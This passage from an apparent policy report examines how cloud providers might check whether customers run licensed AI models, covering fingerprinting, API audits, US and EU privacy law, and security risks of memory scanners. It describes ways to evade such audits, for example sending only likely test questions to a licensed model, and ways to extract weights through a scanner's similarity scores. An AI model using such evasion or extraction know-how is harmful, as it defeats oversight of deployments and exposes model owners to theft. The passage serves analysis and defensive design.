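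Failing to detect compression may not matter for a licence check, because a compressed copy of an unlicensed model is still unlicensed and the test will still identify the right model. Mixing answers from different models is a bigger problem. The researchers tried a statistical test that compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy, and it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model. A customer could also recognise likely test questions and send only those to a licensed model.

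Exact comparison also fails, because different chips and software round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. The researchers set two models to always choose the most probable token and compared the answers from commercial services with those from their own copies. Over 100 questions, the outputs never all agreed. The differences are regular enough that *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* uses them to identify the type of chip, with 84 to 100% accuracy when the model is known.

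The strongest software test compares the probabilities that the running model assigns to each token with those from the tester's own copy of the known model. This can even reveal whether the model has been compressed, but the probabilities also vary with hardware, and many services do not release them. Because the test requires a copy, the tester cannot use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

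Later methods have improved on these results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to detect compression and fine-tuning as well as complete replacement. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in settings between services. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a service answered 10% of requests with a substitute model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But a false alarm rate of several per cent is high for a provider that tests thousands of lawful customers.

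Many commercial services now add hidden instructions, which can make an honest service look as if it runs a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by examining which tools a model uses, such as a search engine or a calculator, instead of what it writes. It distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs tested.

These audits check whether a service runs exactly the model it claims to run, so a customer who openly runs a lawful fine-tuned version would fail. The same customer would pass a fingerprint test, which checks only whether two models are related. Neither test works from outside if the customer runs the model only for its own staff, because the provider then has no service to query.

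### When nothing matches

A failed match is the hardest result to interpret. The customer may have lawfully trained its own model and kept it private. It may be running a registered model that someone has altered too much for it to match. Or the model may be derived from an ordinary public model that nobody has added to the registry.

The registry will probably have gaps. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face do not name a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir compare suspect models with only 37 base models, all of them open, though one base can have thousands of descendants. Their tool can fingerprint another open model of ordinary size in about two minutes, so a provider could fill many of the gaps for open models itself. It would depend on developers to fill the gaps for closed models.

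An altered model can fail to match its source even when nobody is hiding anything. The makers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48 and documented the change. The modelDNA tool reported no match because it does not yet compare models with different numbers of layers. It also has separate verdicts for a suggestive but inconclusive resemblance and for too little evidence. A provider should distinguish these from a true "no match", since an unreadable file format, for example, is not evidence of where a model came from.

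Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an old one, leaves no link between the weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent even if it learned everything from the old model, so proving a breach of a licence that forbids distillation would require other evidence. Comparing the models' answers might show a resemblance, but cannot always explain what caused it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the rare facts that models know and the mistakes they share. By this measure, GPT-5.4 looks like a separate training run from GPT-5, but the method cannot distinguish between a model trained from scratch and one built on a substantially changed base.

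A failed match is weak evidence that a customer is running an unlicensed model. Suppose 1,000 customers each run one large model. Of these, 200 run lawful private models missing from the registry, 30 run unlicensed derivatives of registered models, and the rest run models that match a licensed entry. If fingerprinting identifies 90% of the derivatives, three go undetected, and the provider has 203 unmatched models, of which about 1.5% are unlicensed. If determined customers can hide half of the derivatives, 15 go undetected, and the unlicensed share of unmatched models rises to 7%.

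Registering more lawful models would make a failed match more informative. If 180 of the 200 private developers supplied fingerprints, only 20 lawful models would remain unmatched, and the 15 hidden derivatives would make up 43% of the unmatched models. A modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so a developer could register a model without handing over all its weights. But the fingerprint contains samples of the real weights, and some developers may not want to share even those.

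## Privacy, contracts and the law on inspection

A provider that can technically read a customer's memory may still have no right to. AWS, Microsoft and Google allow themselves to look at customers' content only for a few purposes, and a licence check would mostly fall outside them unless a law required it. Such a law would remove the contractual obstacle, but it would raise constitutional objections in the United States and conflict with the European Union's ban on general monitoring duties. Neither American nor EU law currently requires a provider to find out which models its customers run.

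### What the contracts allow

In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It must tell the customer about any such legal requirement unless the law forbids it to. A licence check that AWS made on its own initiative would probably fit neither exception, but the legal exception would cover a check that Congress required.

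AWS could already ask customers which model they run and ask to see its licence, though. The service terms of AWS (2026) make customers responsible for the licences of any software they run, and require them to supply information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance with the agreement. If AWS reasonably believes that some content breaks the law or infringes somebody's rights, it can ask the customer to remove it and can disable it after two business days. Resource names and tags are not customer content under the terms, so the promise of privacy does not cover a label such as "kimi-production", although the customer can choose a different label.

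AWS has also announced that it wrote the Nitro System's bar on staff access into these terms, so adding an inspection tool would break a contractual promise. AWS can change its standard customer agreement at any time by posting a new version, but large customers often negotiate their own agreements, which AWS cannot change without their consent.

Google's terms come closer to permitting a check. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, the customer instructs Google to process its data to "provide, secure, and monitor" the services. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, staff may also open content to confirm that a customer is following Google's terms of service, or to check that its use is consistent with rules such as those on money laundering. If Google's terms required customers to run only licensed models, staff could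 review a suspicious machine for the first of these reasons. But under the addendum, Google has no obligation to assess customers' data for information subject to specific legal requirements.

Microsoft's terms are stricter. In the April 2025 edition of its data protection addendum, Microsoft (2025) counts software and files that customers supply as customer data, which would include a model's weights. It may use the data to provide its services, which includes troubleshooting and keeping them secure. It may also calculate statistics for purposes such as billing, but without analysing the content. Azure's security policy, as Microsoft describes it, allows no Microsoft user or administrator accounts on customers' virtual machines, which rules out root access in the literal sense. The April 2025 terms stay fixed for the length of a subscription, so Microsoft would usually have to wait for a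 renewal before adding a right to inspect. (Microsoft (2026) now offers a November 2026 edition.)

The companies' exceptions for legal orders have so far affected few business customers, at least at Microsoft. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 law enforcement requests about enterprise customers worldwide. It had to disclose content in 45 cases, none involving content kept in Azure by a commercial, public-sector or educational customer. The count excludes US national security orders. Routine licence checks, by contrast, would apply to every large AI customer, including those not suspected of wrongdoing.

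### Whether a compulsory check is a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally cover a private company that searches customers' data for its own reasons. Lu argues that a law compelling providers to search could turn them into government agents. To decide whether a company is an agent, some courts ask whether it mainly meant to help the government, while others also ask whether the government compelled it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for known child abuse images, because no statute required it to scan. A licensing law that ordered scans would impose that requirement.

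A lawful check is hard to design. Cloud providers' contracts mostly forbid voluntary checks, although the Constitution hardly restricts them. The contracts allow checks that the government requires, but courts may treat those as government searches.

Lu then considers whether customers can reasonably expect their cloud data to stay private. Courts have accepted passwords and encryption as evidence that someone wanted privacy, and one has compared encrypted files to items in opaque containers. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of digital data. *Riley v. California* (2014) generally required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) protected 127 days of a phone's location records, even though the phone companies held them. Lu reasons that customers who encrypt their data in the cloud have deliberately excluded others and are relying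 on providers' written promises not to access the data.

Usage data gets less protection. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects the doctrine to cover billing records and measurements of computing use, but not encrypted content. On this view, Congress could make providers report how many accelerators a customer uses. The government would ordinarily need a warrant to make providers read the weights, and a warrant requires probable cause, which the government cannot have against every customer at once.

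### The case that inspection would be constitutional

Lu's argument is weaker for data that customers have not encrypted against the provider. Most inference today uses such data, and only the provider's system design and promises keep the provider from accessing the weights. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that even encryption creates no constitutional right to privacy. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment had not historically protected. Lu answers that later Supreme Court decisions pay more attention to how people use technology. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) notes that the Court called *Carpenter* a narrow decision. That case also concerned a person's movements, which reveal far more about private life than a company's choice of model.

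Customers may also have consented. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a court found that a user had agreed to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting its terms of service. Other courts have held that such terms do not remove the expectation of privacy, and Kerr thinks they should be irrelevant to consent. Lu finds nothing in the big providers' current terms that clearly tells customers to expect monitoring on behalf of law enforcement. Congress could order providers to add such a warning. But if every large provider had to include it, customers who need thousands of accelerators would have no alternative, and a court might doubt that they had agreed voluntarily.

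The government's best argument probably comes from decisions on closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a warrantless search of a vehicle junkyard because the trade was closely regulated and the law limited inspectors' powers. If Congress licensed advanced models, inspecting a licensed deployment might resemble inspecting a licensed gun dealer. However, in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to treat hotels this way and said it had recognised only four such industries. The comparison also suits licence holders better than other customers, and to find an unlicensed model, a provider has to search machines used by customers who hold no licence and may not need one.

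The Court also said in *Patel* that a business must normally have a chance to contest an inspection demand before a neutral decision-maker. This suggests a narrower procedure. A regulator could send a demand to one customer, perhaps because its power use did not match the model it had declared, and the customer could object before anyone inspected the machine. This would be much easier to defend than a scan of the whole cloud, though it would find far fewer unlicensed models.

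Scanning a whole cloud resembles a "reverse warrant", under which a company searches all its users for those who match a description. Police use one kind, the geofence warrant, to find out whose phones were near a crime. *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, an opinion article in The American Spectator, reports that the Supreme Court limited broad geofence warrants in 2026, and that an appeals court ruling in March deepened a split over how far the government may follow up a company's search of users' files. As of 2025, according to Lu, two appeals courts required a warrant before police opened material that software had flagged and no employee had viewed, while two others did not.

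The same problem would arise with models. An automatic scanner might report only that some blocks of weights match a registered model. If officials then examined the whole memory, they would see users' conversations and passwords that the scanner had not reported. The stricter courts would require a warrant for that examination.

### Compelled decryption as compelled speech

Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu thinks reports of computing use would pass this test but a provider's opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously might not.

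A licence check falls somewhere between these. A provider can state as plain fact that a file's hash is on the list, but a finding that the model derives from a registered one may depend on a similarity score and a threshold that experts dispute. A law that required the provider to report the score, and left the conclusion to the regulator, would be safer than one that made the provider declare a customer unlicensed.

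A law that makes providers write software to bypass their own encryption is a harder case. Apple objected to such a demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled on the objection. Lu argues that encryption code expresses a company's views on privacy as well as performing a function, and that making a company undermine it forces the company to contradict its own message. Courts would then ask whether the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu believes that a backdoor into everybody's data would fail this test, because only a small fraction of the data concerns dangerous models and determined users could add their own encryption.

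This argument looks weaker than the one based on the Fourth Amendment. Courts distinguish code that communicates ideas from code that only does a job, and an inspection routine inside a hypervisor is not written to communicate ideas to anyone. If every technical requirement that contradicted a company's advertising counted as compelled speech, much ordinary safety regulation would be in doubt. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required American telephone carriers to build networks that police can wiretap. But the same law also supports Lu, because it exempts information services and does not require carriers to decrypt messages when only the customer holds the key.

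Congress could also avoid the compelled-code problem by regulating the customer. It could, for instance, require a customer to prove its model's identity, perhaps with a signed statement from the hardware, before renting a large cluster. The provider would not have to break any encryption.

### Disclosing what the provider finds

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly restricts what a provider may disclose. It bars companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing to the public from revealing the contents of customers' communications, with exceptions such as consent or an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act typically covers cloud computing companies. The government can compel disclosure, usually with a warrant for contents and a lesser order for other records.

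Users' conversations with a model appear to count as contents. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that courts already treat search queries as contents, even though a computer receives them. Federal agents cited the Act when they applied for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn admits that they may have copied the wording from an old template, but notes that the FBI obtained a warrant for a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

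It is less clear whether model weights count as contents. The Act protects material that a customer transmits to a provider for storage or computer processing, which could include a model uploaded to a rented machine. The protection applies only if the provider is not authorised to access the material to provide any service other than storage or processing. A contract that gave the provider a general right to inspect might therefore weaken the Act's protection for everything else on the machine. A right limited to comparing weights with a list would carry less risk.

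A provider that recognises an unlicensed model and refuses to run it, without reporting it, has disclosed nothing. If it voluntarily reports the model to a regulator, it may be disclosing contents, because the Act defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Even looking up a hash could be a disclosure if the registry runs on a government server. Providers could avoid this by downloading the registry and comparing the hashes themselves.

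The Act also restricts who can receive telemetry. Providers may share non-content records with private companies, but generally not with the government unless the customer consents or the government uses legal process. A regulator that wanted regular usage reports would need a statute requiring them, even if the Constitution allowed such a requirement.

### Data protection and monitoring duties in the EU

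The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. Most weights contain no information about any particular person, although the EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The GDPR more clearly covers users' conversations held in the same memory, so a scanner that reads them is probably processing personal data, even if it doesn't keep them.

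The GDPR distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under their contracts, Google Cloud and Microsoft normally act as processors for their customers' personal data. A processor must follow the customer's documented instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If it reads conversations for its own purposes, the law treats it as a controller, and it needs its own legal basis.

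A European licensing law could supply that basis, but an American one could not, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law. A provider could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping unlicensed models off its machines, but it would have to weigh that interest against users' rights. That would not be enough for health data and other sensitive categories, which need a separate justification. The GDPR also requires companies to use no more data than they need, which favours a scanner that keeps only hashes.

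Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor the information they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Cloud computing is one of the Act's examples of hosting, though a court might have to decide whether that includes rented accelerators on which storage is only incidental. Under the Act, providers may still investigate voluntarily, and doing so in good faith does not by itself remove their protection from liability for customers' content.

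EU law does permit orders about specific content. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove an insulting post and any identical or equivalent posts, provided Facebook did not have to judge equivalence for itself. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court rejected an order requiring a social network to filter all its users' files for copyrighted works, indefinitely and at its own expense.

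Under these cases, a list of forbidden models is easier to defend than a list of approved ones. If the European Commission withdrew one model from the market, a host could probably be ordered to stop running exact copies of it. A duty to compare every customer's model with a register of licences would be much more like the filter in *SABAM*. Fine-tuned copies are hard to deal with even under a specific order, because someone has to decide whether a similarity of 0.9 makes two models equivalent. The EU could write an exception to Article 8 into a new law, but the Court also based *SABAM* on fundamental rights, which an ordinary law cannot override.

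### Why matching child abuse images is easier

American law already requires online companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The statute expressly does not require them to search for it. Many search anyway, by comparing hashes of users' files with hashes of known images. Lu notes that several appeals courts have declined to treat these companies as government agents because the searches are voluntary.

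Under the same arrangement for models, a provider would have to report an unlicensed model it knew about, but would not have to look for one. This would suit managed services, where the provider loads the model itself. It would produce few reports from AWS's rented machines, because AWS cannot see their contents. Because the duty depends on knowledge, it would also give other providers a reason to avoid finding out whether a model is licensed.

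Voluntary scanning works for images partly because they are much easier targets.

| | Known abuse image | Running model |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lawfully have it | Practically nobody | Some customers, in some countries, for some uses |
| Where the provider looks | Files in a service that it operates | Memory that it often cannot read |
| Effect of small changes | Hashes designed for images survive resizing and compression | Exact hashes fail; fingerprints can confuse permitted and forbidden versions |
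| Reference list | Shared lists of confirmed images | No general registry, and many private models missing |
| Confirming a match | A trained reviewer can look at the picture | Someone has to test the model and find its licence |

The most important difference is who may lawfully hold the item. Once a reviewer has confirmed an abuse image, the provider can report it without asking about the user's contracts, customers or revenue. A perfect match with Kimi K2.5's weights does not prove that anything illegal has happened, because anyone can download them and most users comply with the terms. Companies also have strong business reasons to remove abuse images. In one case, Microsoft explained that such material could seriously damage its reputation, and the court accepted this as an independent reason to search. A provider would find it harder to show a comparable interest in finding customers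 who lack a model licence.

### Rules that identify the customer

The main American proposals for cloud oversight concern customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US providers verify who their foreign customers are and report any they knew to be training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Lu points out that the draft required no active scanning, though it left open how anyone would judge a model's potential for misuse.

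The draft implemented two presidential orders. One, Executive Order 14110, was the basis for the reports on training until it was revoked in 2025. The revocation did not affect the other order, which dates from President Trump's first term and concerns identifying foreign cloud customers. But that order tells a department to write rules and does not itself oblige providers to check anyone's identity.

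The United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. The version of the Remote Access Security Act that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would let the Commerce Department control foreign users' remote access to restricted hardware much as it controls exports. A licence under this bill would cover a customer's access to chips, but it would not show that the model running on them was approved or that its owner had agreed to its use.

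Customer identification still helps with a licence check, because a provider has to know whom to ask for documents. But a customer's identity doesn't show whether it may run the model, since a bank with a spotless record can run a stolen model by mistake and a company using a false name can run an open model that needs no licence. Lu also mentions shell companies, stolen credentials and bought accounts as ways around identity checks.

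### Whether checks could be limited to very large customers

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues discuss how compute providers might help oversee AI systems that people run for themselves. They warn that so many people depend on a few providers that monitoring those providers' users could mean monitoring much of society. The providers also have their own commercial interests. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* observed in 2023 that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, might have to report on a start-up using Azure to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

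Supporters of oversight can reply that checks need only cover very large deployments, much as Heim and colleagues limit their account to frontier AI. A threshold of 1,000 accelerators, for example, would exempt almost every student, small company and hospital that rents a machine. It would also reduce the number of firms whose trade secrets a provider could see.

However, a size limit protects customers better than it protects the people who use their services. If each accelerator has 55 gigabytes for conversations, as in the earlier B200 example, 1,000 accelerators would have 55 terabytes. At 100 kilobytes per token and an average of 5,000 tokens per conversation, that is enough for about 110,000 conversations at once. Over a day, the machines could serve millions of people. Inspecting one such customer could therefore expose more private conversations than inspecting thousands of small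 customers.

What the inspection program can read and keep therefore matters as much as the threshold. A program that outputs only "match" or "no match", and that outsiders can examine, would be far less intrusive than an administrator's login. The threshold could also be lowered later, since the same program would work on small customers. Pfefferkorn cites Google's experience with geofence warrants as a warning. After Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

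### What business customers have accepted

A dispute in 2026 gives some evidence of how companies react when a supplier looks at their data for safety reasons. In June, Anthropic changed the policy for its Fable model so that it could retain customers' data, which it said was only to prevent misuse of the model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which summarises reporting by The Information, describes how several customers responded. Nvidia kept Fable away from sensitive work and used its own AI instead. The drug company Novo Nordisk continued to use Claude for some tasks but banned its staff from giving it proprietary data. A large American utility cancelled a planned test of Fable.

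Most of these companies limited what they shared instead of leaving, so they evidently tolerated some oversight. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that let OpenAI and Anthropic collect technical usage data, though it complains that neither clearly explains what this includes. Customers might also grudgingly accept a licence check based on usage data.

The comparison with memory inspection is imperfect, because Anthropic retained what customers sent it, whereas a scanner could discard everything except a few hashes. But Anthropic's customers could keep their secrets out of Fable, while a company running its own model on rented machines could not keep them out of the memory the provider would scan. The examples also come from a report about companies that objected, so they do not show how many others accepted the change.

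The customers with the most to protect also have alternatives. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own servers, disconnected from outside networks. The utility that cancelled its test had asked Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention, and Anthropic refused. A cloud provider also could not safely promise never to inspect what a customer runs, because a later law might require it to.

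## Security risks of giving the provider access

An inspector that can read a model's weights to identify the model can also copy them, and so can an intruder who takes over the inspector's tools. A thief with the weights needs little more than suitable hardware to run the model without its safeguards. Security and verification are two of the roles that Heim and colleagues give providers. A provider can do both with usage data, but the roles conflict when it verifies a model by reading memory, because that access makes the model harder to secure.

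Giving the provider access raises the risk of weight theft mainly for closed models, since anyone can already download the weights of open ones. Inspection could also help owners by finding stolen models on rented machines. But owners most fear theft by foreign governments, which could probably run a stolen model in their own data centres, where cloud providers couldn't inspect it.

### What AI companies and security researchers ask of a host

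*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) and draws on interviews with about 30 experts. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

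*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft. The requirements describe an isolated network for a laboratory's internal work, so they are stricter than a public service could meet.

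Two documents from 2025 are closer to ordinary hosting. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model on a cloud whose operator cannot read it. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed the controls it had adopted for its own weights and said that partners hosting its models must have equivalent ones. (The report refers to version 2.2 of the company's safety policy. The current version is 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).)

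| Requirement or recommendation | Source | Effect of inspecting memory |
|---|---|---|
| No third-party service has access to the weights | RAND, SL3 | Breaks it, because the provider's scanner is such a service |
| Even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly | RAND, SL3 | Breaks it if the provider's staff get root access |
| A second person approves each access, which then expires | Anthropic | Breaks it if scans run continuously |
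| The provider installs no programs in the customer's machine | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Breaks it if the scanner runs inside the machine |
| Protected code that handles the weights outputs only the model's answers | RAND, SL4 | Breaks it, even if the scanner outputs a single word |
| Accelerators can refuse access to the host | Thiergart and colleagues | Makes inspection from the host impossible |
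| Outgoing data stays below a fixed limit | RAND, Anthropic, Thiergart and colleagues | Compatible if the scanner hashes the weights on the spot, but not if it sends them elsewhere |

The limit on outgoing data works because models are so large. One of RAND's examples allows 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying out a 1-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

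Companies that rent ordinary cloud machines already fall short of some of these demands. RAND allows a cloud at SL3 if the network is reserved for sensitive data, but suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4. Compulsory inspection would make it harder for such companies to improve their security. Thiergart and colleagues urge these companies to press chip makers now for accelerators that can shut out the host, because such features take years to develop. A law that required host access would call for the same chip makers to supply accelerators that let the host in.

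### What a scanner adds to the existing risk

A supporter of inspection could reply that providers can often read the weights already. Cohere's *Security Model*, which explains the AI company's hosted service to customers, warns that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. An intruder who controls the hypervisor could write a memory reader even if no law required providers to have one.

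This reply is somewhat persuasive for providers that already scan memory, as Google does, but less so for AWS, which designed its system to have no such access. A scanner would also help an intruder on any cloud. Finding the weights and piecing them together across several accelerators is hard, and the scanner would include tools that do this on every common chip and serving program.

Regular inspection would also make theft harder to notice. At SL4, RAND calls for an alert whenever anything interacts with the weights in an unfamiliar way. If a scanner read the whole model every day, a complete read would become familiar, so defenders would have to detect a theft from where the data went afterwards.

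More people would also have access. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights, though its experts disagreed about whether such small numbers were necessary or feasible. Anthropic's 2025 standard was not meant to stop insiders who can obtain access to systems that process its weights. If a provider's employees count as insiders, that group would include the engineers who maintain a scanner.

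Customers might never hear about a flaw in the scanner. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that providers do not fully disclose flaws that they can fix without customers' help. The US board that investigated a major 2023 breach at Microsoft no longer exists. The Atlantic Council also describes a 2025 flaw in Nvidia's container software that put customers at risk whichever cloud they used. If every provider adopted the same licence scanner, a flaw in it would likewise put customers of every provider at risk.

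### The 2024 telecom intrusions

US law requires carriers to make their networks accessible to police wiretaps, and foreign spies have targeted those networks. In October 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that they were investigating Chinese state-linked intrusions into commercial telecom networks. In November, the agencies said the intruders had breached several companies, stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

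The intruders obtained data connected with the government's lawful surveillance. A licence scheme would produce similar data, including a list of which models each customer runs and which customers the provider suspects. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to choose targets even if it never obtained any model weights.

The case does not prove that the wiretap requirement caused the breach. The agencies' November statement did not explain how the intruders got in, and carriers would keep the kind of call records that were stolen even without the requirement. A wiretap system also has to send the contents of calls to an outside party, whereas a licence scanner can check a model without sending out any weights.

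The intruders' patience may be more relevant. CISA and its partners (2025) later described a wider campaign that overlapped with the group known as Salt Typhoon and sought long-term access to networks around the world. An intruder who stayed hidden in a scanner for a year could reach each new model customers loaded in that time.

### The CrowdStrike failure

A privileged monitor can also cause damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its monitoring program for Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that the check that should have caught the update's faulty content was also flawed. When Falcon loaded the update, it tried to read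 memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

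The update contained configuration data, not new program code. A licence scanner would need the same kind of update whenever the registry gained a model or a serving program changed how it stored weights. Auditors could approve every line of the scanner's code and still miss an error that appeared only when the scanner loaded a particular registry entry.

AI servers mostly run Linux, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux machines were not affected. However, this was because they did not use the faulty file, so it does not show that a scanner for Linux servers would be safe. The risk depends more on where the scanner runs. Falcon ran inside the machines it crashed, whereas a program that only reads a virtual machine's memory from outside could fail without stopping the customer's work. A scanner built into the accelerator's driver would be riskier, because the model needs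 that driver to run.

The provider could limit the damage by trying each update on a few servers first. It would also have to decide what happens when the scanner stops working. If models could start only after a successful check, a broken scanner would block every restart until somebody fixed it. If they could start anyway, an attacker could avoid inspection by crashing the scanner.

### A scanner that answers only "match" or "no match"

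A scanner could compare the weights with the registry inside the host and send out only its verdict. If an attacker could make each verdict reveal one chosen bit of the weights, one verdict every half hour would leak only about 17,500 bits, or 2 kilobytes, a year. A million verdicts a second would leak a 1-terabyte model in about three months, so the scanner needs a strict limit on how often it sends verdicts.

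Provider access also needs a limit on what anyone can ask. RAND warns that code which reads a single weight on request is dangerous, because someone can run it repeatedly until they have the whole model. A test that checks whether weights match a hash can leak them in the same way. If a user could test one sixteen-bit weight against a chosen hash, they could try all 65,536 possible values. Nobody could guess the contents of a 10-megabyte block this way.

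Reporting similarity scores is riskier than reporting exact matches. If a scanner reports the cosine similarity between the customer's weights and a reference, an attacker can supply a reference with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. The score is then the weight in that position divided by a constant. Repeating this for every position reveals all the sampled weights up to the same constant. The scanner should therefore accept only signed references from the registry, compare large blocks and report only whether the score passes the threshold.

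These limits apply only while the scanner works as designed. The scanner has the weights in its own memory, and an intruder who takes control of it can ignore its rules on output. A separate device that physically limits outgoing data would still slow theft of the weights, but it would protect a model's design much less, because a few numbers describing an unusual architecture would fit within almost any data limit. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

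### Small code that outsiders can audit

Publishing the scanner's code would let customers check that it has no function for exporting weights. Auditors are less likely to miss a mistake if there is little code to read. AWS has already proved properties of a small privileged component, its Nitro Isolation Engine. But a licence scanner would need to support many chips, number formats and serving programs, and its code would grow with each one. The provider could keep the privileged part small by having it only fetch and hash memory, but the scanner could then recognise only exact copies of a model.

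Auditing the source code is not enough, because the program that runs may differ from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the environment in which developers build such programs as an "extremely fruitful target" for attackers. They suggest reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source separately and check that they get identical programs. Customers would also need evidence that the provider had installed that program.

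Audits and reproducible builds make it much less likely that the scanner contains a hidden export function, but they do not protect against an intruder who controls the underlying hypervisor and can read the same memory without using the scanner.

### Approval by two people

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This reduces the risk from one dishonest employee or one stolen account. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example by opening the files directly. At SL4, it also wants changes to the code that handles the weights to wait at least 24 hours before taking effect. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

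Two employees can still collude. Thiergart and colleagues repeat standard government advice to consider rotating the people who approve requests, which makes collusion harder. Both approvers would normally work for the provider, so they offer little protection if the provider itself, or a government with power over it, wants the weights.

The customer could act as the second approver. This would protect an honest customer well, but a dishonest one could refuse access. The provider would have to treat refusal as suspicious, even though a customer might refuse only to protect its secrets.

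Staff could not approve every automated scan by hand, since the provider in the earlier cost example would make 12,500 checks a day if it scanned daily. Manual approval is more practical for changes to the scanner or the registry, and for the rare cases in which staff need to look at memory themselves.

### Logs that the customer can see

A log of every scan would show customers when the provider had read their memory and on whose authority. The provider's employees would know that unusual access could be discovered, and customers could complain about a scan that had no stated reason. For SL4, RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit, for example by using hardware that sends them one way to a separate network. Otherwise, an intruder with full control of the host could delete the evidence.

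Even a perfect log usually reveals a theft too late to prevent it. Copying a trillion-weight model out of eight accelerators takes 2.5 seconds at the speeds assumed earlier. Sending the copy out of the data centre takes longer, so an immediate alert might still help if the network limits outgoing data.

Logs of the provider's access also help dishonest customers avoid detection. A customer that saw scans every Tuesday could run its unlicensed model on other days. The provider could publish each entry a few weeks late, but an honest customer would then also learn of a theft weeks late.

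### Access only after a stated trigger

The provider could keep the scanner switched off until it had a specific reason to use it, such as a court order or a mismatch between a customer's power use and the model the customer had declared. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly recommend keeping the system that holds the decryption keys offline until the model needs them.

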